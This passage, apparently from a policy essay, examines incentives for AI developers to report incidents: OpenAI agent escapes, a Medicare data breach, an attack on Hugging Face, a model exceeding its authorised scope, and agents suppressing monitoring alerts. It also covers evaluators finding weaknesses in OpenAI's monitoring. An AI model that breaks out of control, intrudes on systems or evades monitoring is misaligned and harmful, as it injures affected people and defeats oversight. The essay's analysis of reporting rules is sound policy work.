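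Trump has rejected government restraint more broadly. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported, and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Since its 2025 plan *Winning the Race*, his administration has mainly argued that the United States must stay ahead of its competitors, above all China. This argument resembles the threat mechanism that Carnegie and Carson describe for weapons. If it persuades enough voters, condemning an American company may only lead to calls to protect it.

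The pauses cost more than the promises, because delaying a product loses a company money and gives its rivals time. On 18 August OpenAI said that it had suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After the escape on 20 September it said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

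It's hard to say how much of this was due to condemnation. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, since agents had also broken into its internal systems. It also chose when each pause began and the terms on which it ended. Its disclosure does seem to have improved. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia after recording the Medicare breach, but reported the September escape within about five days. The criticism over Hugging Face probably contributed, although the later incident was also simpler to investigate.

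### Why condemnation can reward silence

Much of California's case rests on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators about more than 80. The complaint also cites OpenAI's reports that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state would have had much less to quote from a developer that had never looked for such failures.

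If a company attracts lawsuits and headlines whenever it publishes an incident, its competitors learn to publish less, and the most open company may end up looking the most reckless. Nobody knows how reckless the others are by comparison. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, but such a count depends heavily on what developers reveal.

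OpenAI, however, is only partly an example of a company punished for its honesty. About two-thirds of the incidents it described to investigators were not public, and Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI did. The state can fairly say that it is suing over misleading assurances as well as the incidents.

Suppose a company loses R in fines and reputation if it reports an incident, and C if it is caught hiding it. If the chance of being caught is q, the company expects to lose q × C by hiding the incident, so it has an incentive to report only when q is greater than R/C. The figures in the table are invented.

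| Treatment of the company | R | C | Reporting is cheaper if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty either way | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Double penalty for hiding | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Five times the penalty for hiding | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| As above, with half the penalty for prompt reports | 5 | 50 | 10% |

If critics condemn a reported incident as harshly as a hidden one, a company that cares only about limiting harm to itself will report only when discovery is certain. Treating concealment more harshly or reporting more leniently makes disclosure more likely. If reported incidents drew a tenth of the condemnation, the company would report when the chance of discovery exceeded 10 percent, but the real chance may be lower than that. Services Australia had not noticed the Medicare breach in 83 days, and there is no sign that it would have done so without the email. OpenAI told it anyway, so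 companies evidently have other motives too, such as fear of leaks, legal advice or a wish to behave properly.

The calculation assumes that the company knows about the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records. A company that expects to be punished for what it finds may prefer not to search.

### Making companies report

After the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he could not be sure it was unprecedented because reporting is still voluntary. That is broadly true in the United States, although California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents since January 2026. Its categories mostly concern deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside them. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 will also require reports.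 In Australia, the review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour, in which a model departs from what its developers intended (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)).

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Even a company that cares mainly about its image has reason to support this duty, because when every company has to report, a report no longer makes one look worse than the rest. Deciding which incidents must be reported is difficult, because a narrow definition misses the warnings that come before serious harm, such as the escape in May, while a broad one could overwhelm officials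 with thousands of trivial cases. The reports also need a competent reader, preferably one who checks them more than once a day.

Reports depend on the records behind them. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from traces in its systems, and OpenAI could date the Medicare breach weeks later because it had kept its logs. A law could require developers to keep such records for several years and make it an offence to destroy them. Preserved logs make a finding possible, but it may not be quick or certain, because there is too much for people to read unaided. METR used AI to analyse the agents' transcripts, but its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous".

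### Outside investigators and leniency

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. The Hugging Face inquiry fell short of this because the accused company chose the investigators and set the dates the inquiry covered. A public body with its own legal powers could have asked about May. Such a body would also need people who understand the systems, and many of them work for the companies or depend on them for access. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" when Australia announced its regulator.

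Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company, could see problems before anyone is hurt. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. METR and Redwood Research had already each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices and that staff accompanied them on site. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

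OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They did better in their report on the Hugging Face attack, where they stated that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions important to the report's conclusions. Companies have good reason to keep trade secrets from rivals, but evaluators can protect those secrets and still warn the public if they are allowed to say that something is missing. Without that permission, their work can still help the company improve, but it gives outsiders little basis for praise or blame.

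Aviation has long offered leniency in exchange for reporting. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential system can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report AI incidents in time. Similar limits would be sensible there, because without them a company could gain immunity for any disaster by reporting it. Protection could cover a first failure that the company reports and repairs, and lapse if the same failure happens again.

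A regulator can promise leniency, but it cannot bind journalists, rivals or an attorney general in another country. They would hold back only if they shared the view that hiding an incident is worse than having one. The Medicare criticism partly reflected this view, since so much of it was about the delay. To apply such a standard fairly, critics need to know when a company's staff first understood what had happened, because a company can send the same email whether it found the breach yesterday or in August. In the Medicare case the public learned of the August date, but the only evidence for it was OpenAI's own record.
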